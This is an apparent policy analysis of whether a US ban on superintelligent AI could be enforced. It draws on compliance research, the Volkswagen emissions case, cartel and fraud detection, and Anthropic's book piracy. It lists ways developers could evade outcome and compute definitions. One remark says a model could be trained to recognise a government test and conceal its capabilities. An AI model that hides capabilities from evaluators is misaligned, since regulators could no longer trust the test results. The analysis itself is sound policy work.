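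These results weaken the case for relying on the American bill's "corporate death penalty". Punishment on its own had no significant effect on companies, though the review doesn't rule out that a threat as severe as dissolution would work. The bill as a whole looks better because it combines licences, inspections, prison sentences and dissolution. But much of that combination would have little effect if the new department can't recognise forbidden work or its head won't look for it.

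The evidence behind Schell-Busey and colleagues' review is thin. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, gives the review a confidence rating of "low". *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praises the reviewers' diligence but notes that the available studies were limited for most of the tests. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan for an updated review, which the Initiative lists as ongoing.

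The review also says nothing about whether social licence or duty can replace enforcement, because Schell-Busey and colleagues included only formal legal measures.

### Whether large firms are easier to regulate

Large and small firms each tend to think the other gets away with more. Large companies told Gunningham and colleagues that inspectors overlooked small ones, while small companies said large ones could use their lawyers to stall.

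The two studies seem to disagree about how large firms respond when other firms are punished. Large chemical companies told interviewers that such punishments didn't influence them at all. But in the survey, the odds of having acted on news of a punishment were 3.5 times as high for firms with at least 100 employees as for smaller firms, after allowing for differences in what managers knew and feared. This may be partly because "large" meant 100 employees in the survey and 1,000 in the chemical interviews. A company with 150 employees can afford someone to review its procedures but may still be afraid of a fine. The chemical interviews are the better guide to frontier developers.

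In *Too Small to Regulate*, Basu and Dixit (2017) argue on theoretical grounds that large firms are easier to regulate because they have more to lose. They compare 100 independent burger shops with a chain of 100. Suppose an honest shop earns 1 and a cheating shop earns 2. Each inspector visits a different shop at random, and a company caught cheating anywhere loses all its profits.

With m inspectors, an independent shop that cheats has a chance of 1 − m/100 of keeping its 2, so cheating is more profitable than honesty unless the government sends at least 50 inspectors. The chain risks the profits of all its shops even if it cheats at only one. With one inspector, a chain that cheats at one shop has a 99% chance of earning 101 and a 1% chance of earning nothing. That averages 99.99, which is less than the 100 it would earn honestly. Cheating at more shops lowers the average further, so one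 inspector is enough to keep the chain honest.

More generally, let n be the number of shops, L the profit of an honest shop and H the profit of a cheating one. The government deters independent shops if

m/n > (H − L) / H,

and deters the chain if

m/n > (H − L) / (nL + H − L).

The second threshold is lower because the chain could lose the profits of every shop. In an intermediate case, six inspectors can deter five companies that own 20 shops each.

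This result seems to help a ban on work that only about five companies can do, especially if the penalty is dissolution, but it depends on the gain from cheating at one shop being small compared with the whole company. Suppose one of the chain's shops could earn an extra 100 by cheating, which would double the company's profits. With one inspector, cheating there would earn an average of 198, and the government would again need 50 inspectors to prevent it, so the chain would be no easier to deter than the independent shops.

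A secret superintelligence project could be such a shop. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to lose, so by this reasoning they should be easier to deter than a developer whose value depends mostly on reaching superintelligence first. But they would be just as hard to deter if they expected superintelligence to be worth more than everything else they own.

Basu and Dixit also point out that a large company's management can do some of the government's monitoring. This would help if a research team broke the ban without permission, but not if the chief executive had ordered the work, since the same managers could then use their control over staff to hide it.

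Basu and Dixit accept that courts might find it excessive to take a company's whole profit, and in real cases the penalty is usually far smaller. Coglianese describes work by the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin on nearly 275 companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. Those prosecuted more than once tended to be larger and to have paid smaller fines relative to their assets or revenue. This suggests that large companies don't behave as if they could lose everything over one offence. It doesn't prove that they are less honest, because a larger company also has more employees who might break a law.

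### The 20–5–75 rule

Regulators often assume that most companies are willing to obey. Many quote a rule attributed to Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War: 20% of firms will obey any regulation, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as the government catches the 5%. Thornton and her colleagues cite it when they suggest that punishing offenders reassures everyone else.

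Bowles had no data for these figures. Coglianese checked Bowles's memoir and reports in an essay for the Cato Institute that the passage describes how ordinary people in Connecticut, not firms, reacted to a wartime ban on driving for pleasure. Bowles put the dishonest share of those people at 2% or 3%. Elsewhere he said that most businesses obeyed price controls, but he didn't divide them into these groups.

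The original story is more relevant to a superintelligence ban than the misquotation. The police could see the cars but couldn't tell whether a driver was enjoying a day out or visiting a sick relative. Similarly, an inspector in a data centre may be unable to tell forbidden training from permitted training. Bowles concluded that governments should avoid unenforceable laws and strictly enforce those that most people support.

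Nobody has found better percentages than his. Coglianese expects the share of firms that resist to vary between industries and to be much higher when a rule is expensive to follow and breaches are hard to detect. Both conditions apply to a superintelligence ban. Even accurate percentages for firms in general would be little help in predicting what five particular companies would do.

### When a law forbids the company's goal

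Most of the rules in these studies were marginal prohibitions, which made a business more expensive to run but let it continue. One electroplater spent over $1 million on upgrades in the 1990s and kept plating metal. A central prohibition forbids something the company exists to do. A superintelligence ban would be central for some developers. OpenAI's charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and defines such intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is close to how the bill defines superintelligence. In 2025, Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

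The ban would threaten these companies' ambitions more than their present income. Google and Meta could still earn money from advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic could sell permitted models if the government let them resume training after the proposed pause. But they would have to give up building superintelligence, which is what some of their leaders and researchers joined to do.

The studies contain one hint of what happens when a rule threatens a firm's existence. About a third of the electroplaters could name a company that had closed because of environmental rules or penalties. Some of those owners may have chosen to close rather than operate illegally. But the researchers spoke only to surviving companies, so they couldn't ask the closed ones whether they had cheated first.

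Implicit general deterrence would start out weak under a new ban. The environmental studies took place more than 25 years after serious enforcement began, and Thornton and her colleagues say their results reveal little about the early years of a regulatory programme. But frontier developers have long experience with other laws, and their lawyers would probably advise them to take this one seriously. That advice would be less persuasive if the administration had said it opposed the ban.

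Social licence seems to be the strongest motive for large firms, and it would discourage open defiance if the public supported the ban. It would do less to prevent a secret breach, because people living near a data centre can't tell what it is training, whereas people living near a chemical plant may notice a leak. Fear of the public also led many large chemical companies to change their approach after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. An AI disaster might have a similar effect on AI firms, but the ban is supposed to work before one happens.

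At first, routines could make AI firms more likely to break a ban. A factory with a treatment system obeys the law unless someone decides to switch the system off, but a frontier laboratory normally trains each model to be more capable than the last, so it would break the ban unless someone decided to stop. Regulators have tried to change such defaults. Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* describes how Australia's competition regulator has, since 1991, encouraged and sometimes forced companies to set up internal compliance programmes. According to Coglianese, research suggests that such programmes improve compliance only slightly, if at all.

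He sees more promise in designs that make a rule physically awkward to break. When the United States was phasing in unleaded petrol, regulations required leaded pumps to have nozzles too big for the tanks of cars that needed unleaded. A developer could similarly set the software that allocates its chips to reject any training run above the legal limit. This would prevent accidental breaches and stop a single team from breaking the rule on its own. Executives could still override the software, but they would probably need help from engineers, who would then know what was happening. The method works for a limit on computing power but not for the definition of superintelligence, which no one can yet express as a number.

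Some companies plan from the start to test or break the law. In his Cato Institute essay, Coglianese cites work by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry on "regulatory entrepreneurship", in which a firm goes ahead with its business and hopes that regulators will leave it alone. He names Uber in its early years and certain cryptocurrency firms as companies with a reputation for pushing legal boundaries. Managers at such companies don't treat compliance as the default, so interviews with electroplaters are little guide to how they behave. An AI developer could likewise release a system that arguably breaks the ban, insist that it is legal and attract as many users as possible before a court decides. If millions of people came to depend on the system, social licence would protect the developer and make the ban harder to enforce.

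## When large firms break such rules in secret

Unlike a company that openly tests a rule, as Uber did, one with a hidden superintelligence project would give regulators nothing to look at. Secret breaches are also hard to study, because researchers mostly see the ones that were discovered. Economists have found ways to estimate how many they miss, and court records show in detail what some large firms, including Anthropic, did in secret.

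### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the share of corporate fraud that stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. It had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company whose fraud came to light that autumn, and it collapsed in the scandal. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for fraud. Other companies received only the usual scrutiny.

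The method compares the two groups.

1. Count the frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.
2. Assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies.
3. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them.
4. Divide the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients. The result is the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

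If fraud came to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, for example, the ordinary companies would be hiding two frauds for every one exposed. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, using four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases exposed | Estimated share that normally comes to light |
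|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is that a third of fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It pools the top two rows, which cover the cases a new auditor was most likely to find. The true share is probably lower, since even the new auditors must have missed some frauds. The estimate would be misleading if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, but they found no sign of that in eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000. By 2004–06, when the extra scrutiny had faded, fraud came to light about equally often in both groups.

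Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. They count alleged fraud, because companies settle securities lawsuits before anyone proves intent. If each of the five frontier developers had a 10% chance of breaking a superintelligence ban in a given year, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance each year that at least one broke it. This isn't a forecast, because misstating accounts is much easier than building a superintelligence, but it shows that the ban would need a higher compliance rate than the 90% that would please most regulators.

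The earlier example of a developer worth $1,000 billion used a 40% chance that someone would discover the breach. If the chance is a third instead, the expected penalty falls from $100 billion to $83 billion, which still exceeds the $50 billion gain. A third may be too high for a secret AI project, though, because federal law does not require audits of training runs, whereas a listed company must have its accounts audited every year.

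### How often authorities catch cartels

Cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, are a closer comparison in one respect, because the managers involved usually know they are breaking the law and organise their work around hiding it.

Economists usually estimate the chance of detection from how long cartels lasted before the authorities caught them. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), a study of Peru, uses such a model, in which cartels form and end at random. If cartels end because they are caught, an average lifetime of a little under seven years suggests that about 15% of surviving cartels are caught each year. Bryant and Eckard introduced the method in 1991 and, as *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* reports, put the yearly chance in the United States at 13% to 17%. A later estimate for Europe was about 13%.

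A cartel with a 15% chance of being detected each year has an 80% chance of being detected within ten years, but only a 28% chance within two. A secret AI project might take two years or less. If success also put the company beyond punishment, a detection rate that eventually catches most cartels would be too slow.

The method uses only cartels that the authorities caught, which is a weakness because the others may be better at hiding. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) uses a technique from ecology to estimate how many go uncaught. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark some, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If very few do, the lake must contain many more fish than anyone has caught. Applied to cartels, the technique suggests that the authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms involved.

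A law can deter firms even when detection is low. Davies and Ormosi estimate that competition authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, by Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, estimates that enforcement deters about two-thirds of that potential harm, and at least half on cautious assumptions, which is several times what authorities detect. The paper uses legal cartels to approximate what firms would do without enforcement, so the estimate depends on how closely illegal cartels would resemble legal ones.

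### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was about to take effect. The company later admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the limit and still attracted enough customers. It also admitted that engineers working for them had written software that recognised the official test. The cars met the limit during the test but emitted up to 35 times as much on the road.

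Regulators checked compliance with this rule by requiring a certificate for every vehicle model, and every application for one included test results. But the test followed a published driving pattern, which the software could recognise. A government test of AI models would have the same weakness if developers knew its contents in advance, because they could train a system to recognise the test and conceal what it can do.

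Six supervisors and other employees took part. All six supervisors ranked below the management board, though one ran a department of about 10,000 people. In the autumn of 2006 engineers objected to the software, with the support of their managers, and took the matter to the supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He told them to go ahead and not to get caught. In 2012 engineers suspected that the software was damaging exhaust systems and explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. Volkswagen then improved the software's ability to detect laboratory tests by using the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during such tests. It installed the new version in cars that customers brought in for maintenance and described it as an improvement.

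The scheme lasted from May 2006 to November 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered it while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They tested three cars on the road, and two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and spent the next 17 months giving regulators false explanations. The deception failed only when the regulators threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee ignored his instructions and told California's air regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), employees were deleting files even after the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used such software.

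Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and agreed to spend about $11 billion to compensate customers and repair environmental damage. The recommended minimum fine under federal sentencing guidelines was $17.1 billion, but the Justice Department reduced it because the company had cooperated and agreed to spend the $11 billion. Six executives and employees also faced criminal charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

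The cheating almost certainly lost money in the end. The $15.3 billion total was about $26,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars involved, far more than a carmaker normally earns on one. It could still have looked profitable in 2006. If Volkswagen expected to earn $3,000 a car (an invented figure), it would have gained $1.8 billion and broken even at a 12% chance of getting caught. A manager who put that chance at one in ten would have gone ahead. There is little sign that anyone made such a calculation at the start. The plea agreement describes a briefing on the possible fines in April 2014, eight years after the work began and a month after the university's results arrived. This is a problem for the argument that outside pressure would be enough, which depends on executives thinking about the consequences when they decide what to build.

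### CFC-11 and the small foam factories

Small producers can behave differently from large ones under a ban, as the case of CFC-11 shows. This ozone-destroying chemical was used to blow bubbles into insulating foam, and under the Montreal Protocol countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had by then found that Chinese foam companies were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Some of the companies said most of their competitors did too. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities began to look for offenders.

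Those foam makers were mostly small businesses with little reputation to protect. The large chemical companies that once made CFCs had left the market years earlier, which fits Basu and Dixit's argument that firms with more to lose are easier to regulate. But size is only part of the explanation. DuPont gave up CFCs, yet it went on emitting PFOA for decades. It could sell substitutes for CFCs, so the ban cost it much less than it cost a workshop competing on price. A frontier developer is also large, but it would have no lawful substitute for superintelligence.

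### Pirated books

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built a library for training its Claude models. In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another pirate site. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

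A founder of Anthropic did the downloading himself, so the company's leadership knew about it from the start. The engineers who chose training material could open the files and search the catalogue. Three authors filed the first lawsuit in August 2024, three and a half years after the first download, and the suit forced the company to hand over internal documents. Even then, the court had trouble finding out which copies Anthropic had used to train which models. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the mix of data in various models but then withdrew it, and the judge held the gaps in the evidence against the company. A prosecutor trying to prove that a training run broke a superintelligence ban could face similar resistance.

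The judge, William Alsup, separated three things that Anthropic had done with books.

- Training Claude on them was fair use, which means that copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission.
- Buying printed books, cutting them up and scanning them was also fair use.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not.

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets the payment at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs. The legal maximum of $150,000 a work would have come to $72 billion, so the company paid about 2% of the most it could have owed. In return, the authors gave up their claims over past copying for training but kept any claims over Claude's output and the company's later conduct.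 Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and notes that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement are suing separately. Several appeals followed in August. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent for other developers.

The piracy cost Anthropic far more than buying the books would have. It settled for $1.5 billion, whereas it later spent what the court called "many millions of dollars" on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. But it began buying them only in 2024, and it had released Claude in March 2023. If the pirated copies helped it release a good model sooner, the time saved may have been worth more than the settlement. A company that broke a superintelligence ban would also gain time, and paying a penalty later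 would not take away its lead.

The evidence about Meta is similar, but the ruling was different. The Authors Guild, which represents writers and is not neutral, says a lawsuit exposed Meta's use of LibGen and another pirate site, Z-Library, with Mark Zuckerberg's approval. In June 2025 another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided that Meta's copying for training was fair use on the evidence before him, because the authors suing Meta had not shown that it harmed the market for their books. He stressed that authors with better evidence could win a similar case, and he did not rule on a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

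### Whether the same conditions apply to superintelligence

Companies seem most likely to cheat in secret when outsiders can't easily see it, the rule blocks something they badly want, they think their rivals are cheating, and few people know about it. The cases don't all fit these conditions equally well.

Whether a secret violation is exposed depends heavily on what evidence outsiders can get. Volkswagen sold the cars that broke the rules, so anyone with the right equipment could measure their emissions on the road. CFC-11 drifted to monitoring stations in other countries. Pirated books stayed on Anthropic's computers, and the copyright holders could find out more only because they had a right to sue. A secret superintelligence project would be harder to expose than any of these, because the company would not sell the system, the work would leave no distinctive trace in the air, and no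 authors would find their own property in it.

A superintelligence ban would also block a more important goal than the rules in these cases did. Selling diesel cars in America was "an important strategic goal" for Volkswagen, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta have argued that AI needs unlicensed material to work. Yet legal routes existed. Anthropic could buy books, and Volkswagen's larger diesels could have used more of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, though this would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing. These companies broke rules to avoid expense and delay. Under a ban, a developer that wanted superintelligence would have no legal way to get it, even a slower or more expensive one.

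Beliefs about rivals explain the foam factories' violations best. A factory that paid for legal chemicals while its neighbours used CFC-11 would lose orders. AI developers may have felt similar pressure, since Anthropic and Meta both used LibGen and a competitor that waited for licences would have had fewer books to train on. Volkswagen's supervisors had a motive to cheat whatever other carmakers did, because their engine couldn't pass the test. Fear of a cheating rival could be much stronger with superintelligence, because the first company to build it might win everything and no company can look inside another's data centres.

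The Volkswagen and Anthropic cases don't fit well with the idea that a secret has to stay within a small group. Volkswagen dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others, and engineers had objected at least twice, yet the scheme lasted nine years. Anthropic's engineers used its library every day. Both companies needed the people who knew to say nothing outside, which is easier than keeping them ignorant. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees do expose a good deal of fraud, as do journalists and industry regulators. But needing many staff for a large project does not by itself make a developer safe from temptation. The best protection may be that some AI researchers think superintelligence could kill them, while engine designers had no comparable fear of nitrogen oxides.

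The book cases are weaker evidence that firms would break a ban than they first appear. Copyright law was unsettled when the firms copied the books, and the courts have so far accepted the training itself. An executive could have believed a judge would excuse the downloads too. The firms risked having to pay damages, and an executive who would take that risk might not risk dissolution and 20 years in prison. Volkswagen is the more worrying example here, since its supervisors knew they were deceiving regulators.

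Anthropic also changed course before anyone sued. It became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and six months before the lawsuit it hired a former Google manager to find another source. The prospect of legal trouble was enough to change what it did, even though no regulator had inspected it. But it kept the pirated files, because it saw no compelling reason to delete a book. A developer that began to fear legal trouble under a superintelligence ban might likewise stop the forbidden training but keep the model it had already trained.

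## Obeying the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose

Unlike Volkswagen, which broke a rule and hid the violation, a company with good lawyers may have nothing to hide if it can arrange its work so that the wording of the rule doesn't cover it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance. She bases her account on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, mainly about tax and company accounts.

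### Tax avoidance as the model

British employers pay a tax called national insurance on salaries. McBarnet describes how financial firms avoided it by paying staff partly in shares, which staff could sell at once. The government then extended the tax to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell at once but which was not traded on any recognised exchange.

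Tax Research UK's *the distinction between tax evasion and tax avoidance is essential* (2020) quotes the British tax authority's description of tax avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Tax evasion, such as hiding income, is illegal. According to *What is Tax Avoidance?* (2024), avoidance has no single legal definition because nobody has managed to write one, and Parliament could outlaw avoidance if somebody had.

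Another of McBarnet's examples is closer to what an AI developer might do. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts. Under a 1985 law, a company was a subsidiary if its parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. Some parents therefore took only half the shares in a company and gave their bank the other half. Each side appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each, so the parent controlled every decision while the debts stayed out of its accounts.

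In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader test, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded with joint ventures in which two partners held equal shares. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, so neither included the debts in its accounts.

### Symbolic compliance and honest disagreement

A firm can also adopt policies, appoint officers and publish reports that show obedience without changing what it does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this symbolic compliance among American employers after the civil rights laws. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises her articles from 1992 and 1999, employers responded to the laws in many ways, and the responses that spread were those that succeeded in showing effort. Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that courts came to defer to such structures.

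*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of that book, picks out three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and lawyers or other professionals who interpret the law for companies. A superintelligence ban would probably meet all three.

American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), objects that courts and regulators can't easily tell an effective programme from an imitation. A firm can therefore continue profitable misconduct and still have its liability reduced. She accepts that most managers are probably sincere. An AI developer might appoint a head of superintelligence compliance and publish quarterly reports. If the proposed department granted charters on that basis, the developer might never have to show what its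 models could do.

Suppose a developer's new model might be a superintelligence. A developer that knows it is one and releases it anyway openly breaks the ban. Removing one skill so that the model falls short of the official test for superintelligence is creative compliance. Setting up a review committee and ignoring its findings is symbolic compliance. But if the developer's engineers and the government's run the same tests and draw different conclusions, this may be a real disagreement rather than evasion.

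One way to recognise creative compliance is to ask whether an arrangement has any use besides escaping the rule. British judges used this test in the 1980s in *Ramsay*, where a circle of loans and sales had created an artificial loss. They observed that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". McBarnet reports that later schemes ran for longer and had a business purpose carefully recorded in the minutes. It is a better sign of honesty if the company describes its plan to the regulator in advance and accepts the answer.

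*Constructing Compliance* points out that research on avoidance tends to assume that everyone agrees on a rule's core meaning and argues only about borderline cases. That assumption is reasonable for a tax on salaries, but much less so for a ban on AI that "exceeds human performance across most domains", because people could disagree about nearly every word of that phrase.

### Ways around a definition by outcome

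The American bill defines superintelligence by outcome, that is, by what the finished system can do. A developer could try at least four lawful-looking ways around this definition.

A developer could rename the project. The new name wouldn't change what the system can do, but it would affect the evidence about what executives knew, which matters because the bill's prison terms are for decision-makers who act recklessly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under a ban, a lawyer would remove a statement like Brockman's before it became public. President Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" in government documents would also help the developer,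 because the term would then describe legal products too.

A developer could avoid the ban by weakening a single skill. If the official test covers 20 domains, "most" means at least 11. A developer whose system beats people in exactly 11 could make it worse than people at translating poetry, keep its superhuman ability in programming and AI research, and restore the missing skill later. Sanders and Casar's first definition guarded against this with a phrase about easy modification, but the later definition that Common Dreams quotes omits it. The part about destroying or disempowering humanity might still cover the system, but nobody can safely test that ability fully.

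An AI firm could divide the work among several companies. Four companies might each train a system that beats people in five of the 20 domains. No single system would exceed human performance in most domains, but a customer who connected all four would have a combined system that did so in all 20. A court would have to decide whether "an AI" meant each system or the combination. The companies could also divide ownership so that no parent legally controlled the others.

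Finally, a developer could move the work abroad. McBarnet mentions North Sea oil companies that avoided national insurance by transferring British staff to overseas agencies. A developer could license its methods to a foreign laboratory and let its researchers move there. It would have to give up more than the oil companies did, though, because the bill's reported bans on owning and funding superintelligence would stop an American parent from keeping or financing the laboratory. Sanders and Casar also want export controls and international agreements to prevent development elsewhere.

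### Ways around a definition by input

A definition by input describes what goes into making the system. The bill's temporary pause uses this kind of definition, with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Training operations are much easier to measure than "most domains", but firms can still make the same four moves.

A developer might stay under a limit on training computation by relabelling some of it. It could have one model write millions of worked examples, train a second model on them, and count the first stage as producing data. It could also give a finished model more computing time for each question, which improves the answers without any more training.

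A developer can easily stay just under a numerical limit. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ would be legal, though only 1% smaller. If a better method then halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, the developer could legally build a model that used to take almost 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials could lower the limit, but only after noticing the improvement.

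Three companies could each train part of a system with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a fourth could join the parts. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be over the limit, but no single company would have reached it. The companies would stay within the wording of the ban, though the system might be worse than one trained in a single large run. A developer could also rent computers in a country whose government had no duty to report the work.

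According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also penalise people and companies that circumvent its restrictions. Many of these workarounds would therefore be illegal if a court recognised their purpose.

McBarnet calls provisions like this "big powers", and her evidence on them is discouraging. From 1991 a British panel could reject company accounts that followed every detailed rule but didn't give "a true and fair view". Ten years later it had never used that power against creative compliance. A separate rule required companies to report the substance of a transaction whatever its legal form, and the panel had used it once, against a small company. Regulators feared that a defeat in court would encourage other companies. The substance rule had taken nine years and four drafts to write. Companies had demanded a lot of guidance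 on it, and some treated the official examples as new rules to work around.

Courts in the United States could also strike down a criminal ban that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

### A lawyer's objection, and the replies

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues against a more extreme kind of outcome definition. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and LessWrong is an online forum with many members who worry about AI risk.

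1. Some proposals define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction.
2. Nobody can show that a system meets this definition until the harm has happened.
3. After an extinction there would be no court to apply the law.
4. A ban must therefore forbid measurable precursors, and developers must be liable for them whatever they intended.

The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which relies on specific quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, rather than a broad category such as weapons that might end humanity. According to the post, companies' lawyers will look for grey areas in a ban without numerical limits, as they do with tax law. The post includes a guess, without data, that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law was meant to stop.

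The second step goes too far, because a law can forbid a capability before anyone uses it. The American bill does this. Its list of precursor characteristics is roughly what the lawyer asks for, but it lacks the precision. The bill's penalties also include prison, whereas the lawyer expected a ban to rely on fines. The warning about grey areas still applies.

One reader pointed out that most proposed bans already limit computing power, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. But computing limits have their own weakness, because a large improvement can need very little extra computation. Another reader recalled that university researchers had added reasoning abilities to an existing model for under $5,000, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. They started with a model that somebody else had trained, so this doesn't show that superintelligence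 would be cheap.

Readers also argued over the former American ban on assault weapons. One used it to argue that campaigners can leave the details to legislators. The lawyer answered that the ban worked as law only because it listed models, features and magazine sizes. A third reader thought the list had failed at its purpose, since it left more powerful hunting rifles legal and banned guns largely for looking military. He wanted governments to publish a long list of forbidden AI work and add that any new route to superintelligence was forbidden too. The lawyer replied that companies would have their lawyers look for ways around whatever text governments signed.

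In the most useful reply, a lawyer in Tokyo wrote that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps the limits of its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. This is one person's account. The system he describes also depends on officials who want to enforce the law. A department whose head disliked the ban could use the same discretion to excuse every company.

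Another proposal was to ban every AI system unless its developer could prove that it could not become dangerous. A critic objected that a similar rule would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. Supporters replied that a law could exempt obviously safe categories. Such exemptions work for nuclear weapons because physicists know how much fissile material a bomb needs. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for superintelligence, so the exemptions would have to start narrow and widen as researchers learned more.

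### What outsiders can do about a vague line

A vague ban hampers auditors and insurers as well as employees and investors. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and an insurer needs to cite an exclusion in its policy to refuse a claim. McBarnet adds that a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone calling it fraud. A developer that lost a case about the meaning of "most domains" might likewise keep its reputation, and therefore its investors and staff.

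Outsiders can sometimes act against a company without a legal definition. *What is Tax Avoidance?* warns companies that newspapers may attack them and customers may leave even if the courts haven't ruled. Christians, a tax scholar at McGill University, thinks relying on such moral pressure instead of a clear legal line is dangerous and leads to incoherent policy in the long run. With superintelligence, customers would also have to know what a company was building before they could object.

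Outsiders can identify a breach of a computation limit much more easily than a breach of a ban on superintelligence. A cloud provider can count operations, and an engineer can report that a run exceeded 10²⁵ operations without judging whether the result is smarter than people. The operation count may still be a poor measure of danger.

### Whether vagueness makes firms more careful

A vague limit with severe penalties may instead keep cautious firms well away from it. A developer can go right up to a sharp limit without legal risk, but each step closer to a vague one raises the chance that a court will find a breach.

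Take the developer worth $1,000 billion again. Suppose that it openly releases a model near the line, that the government has a 50% chance of prosecuting, and that a court which finds a breach will dissolve the company. If c is the chance that the court finds one, the expected penalty in billions of dollars is

0.5 × c × 1,000 = 500c.

If the model is worth $10 billion to the developer, the developer holds back whenever c is above 2%, even if the model is very likely legal. If the model is worth $50 billion, the developer holds back only when c is above 10%. If the chance of prosecution falls to 10%, these thresholds rise to 10% and 50%. Vagueness therefore best deters firms that have little to gain from models near the legal limit and expect the government to prosecute.

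Banks that feared penalties under sanctions and money-laundering laws dropped whole groups of customers, most of them law-abiding. Such penalties can be large. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Barclays moved in 2013 to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money home. But these customers earned large banks very little, so the banks lost almost nothing by being too careful.

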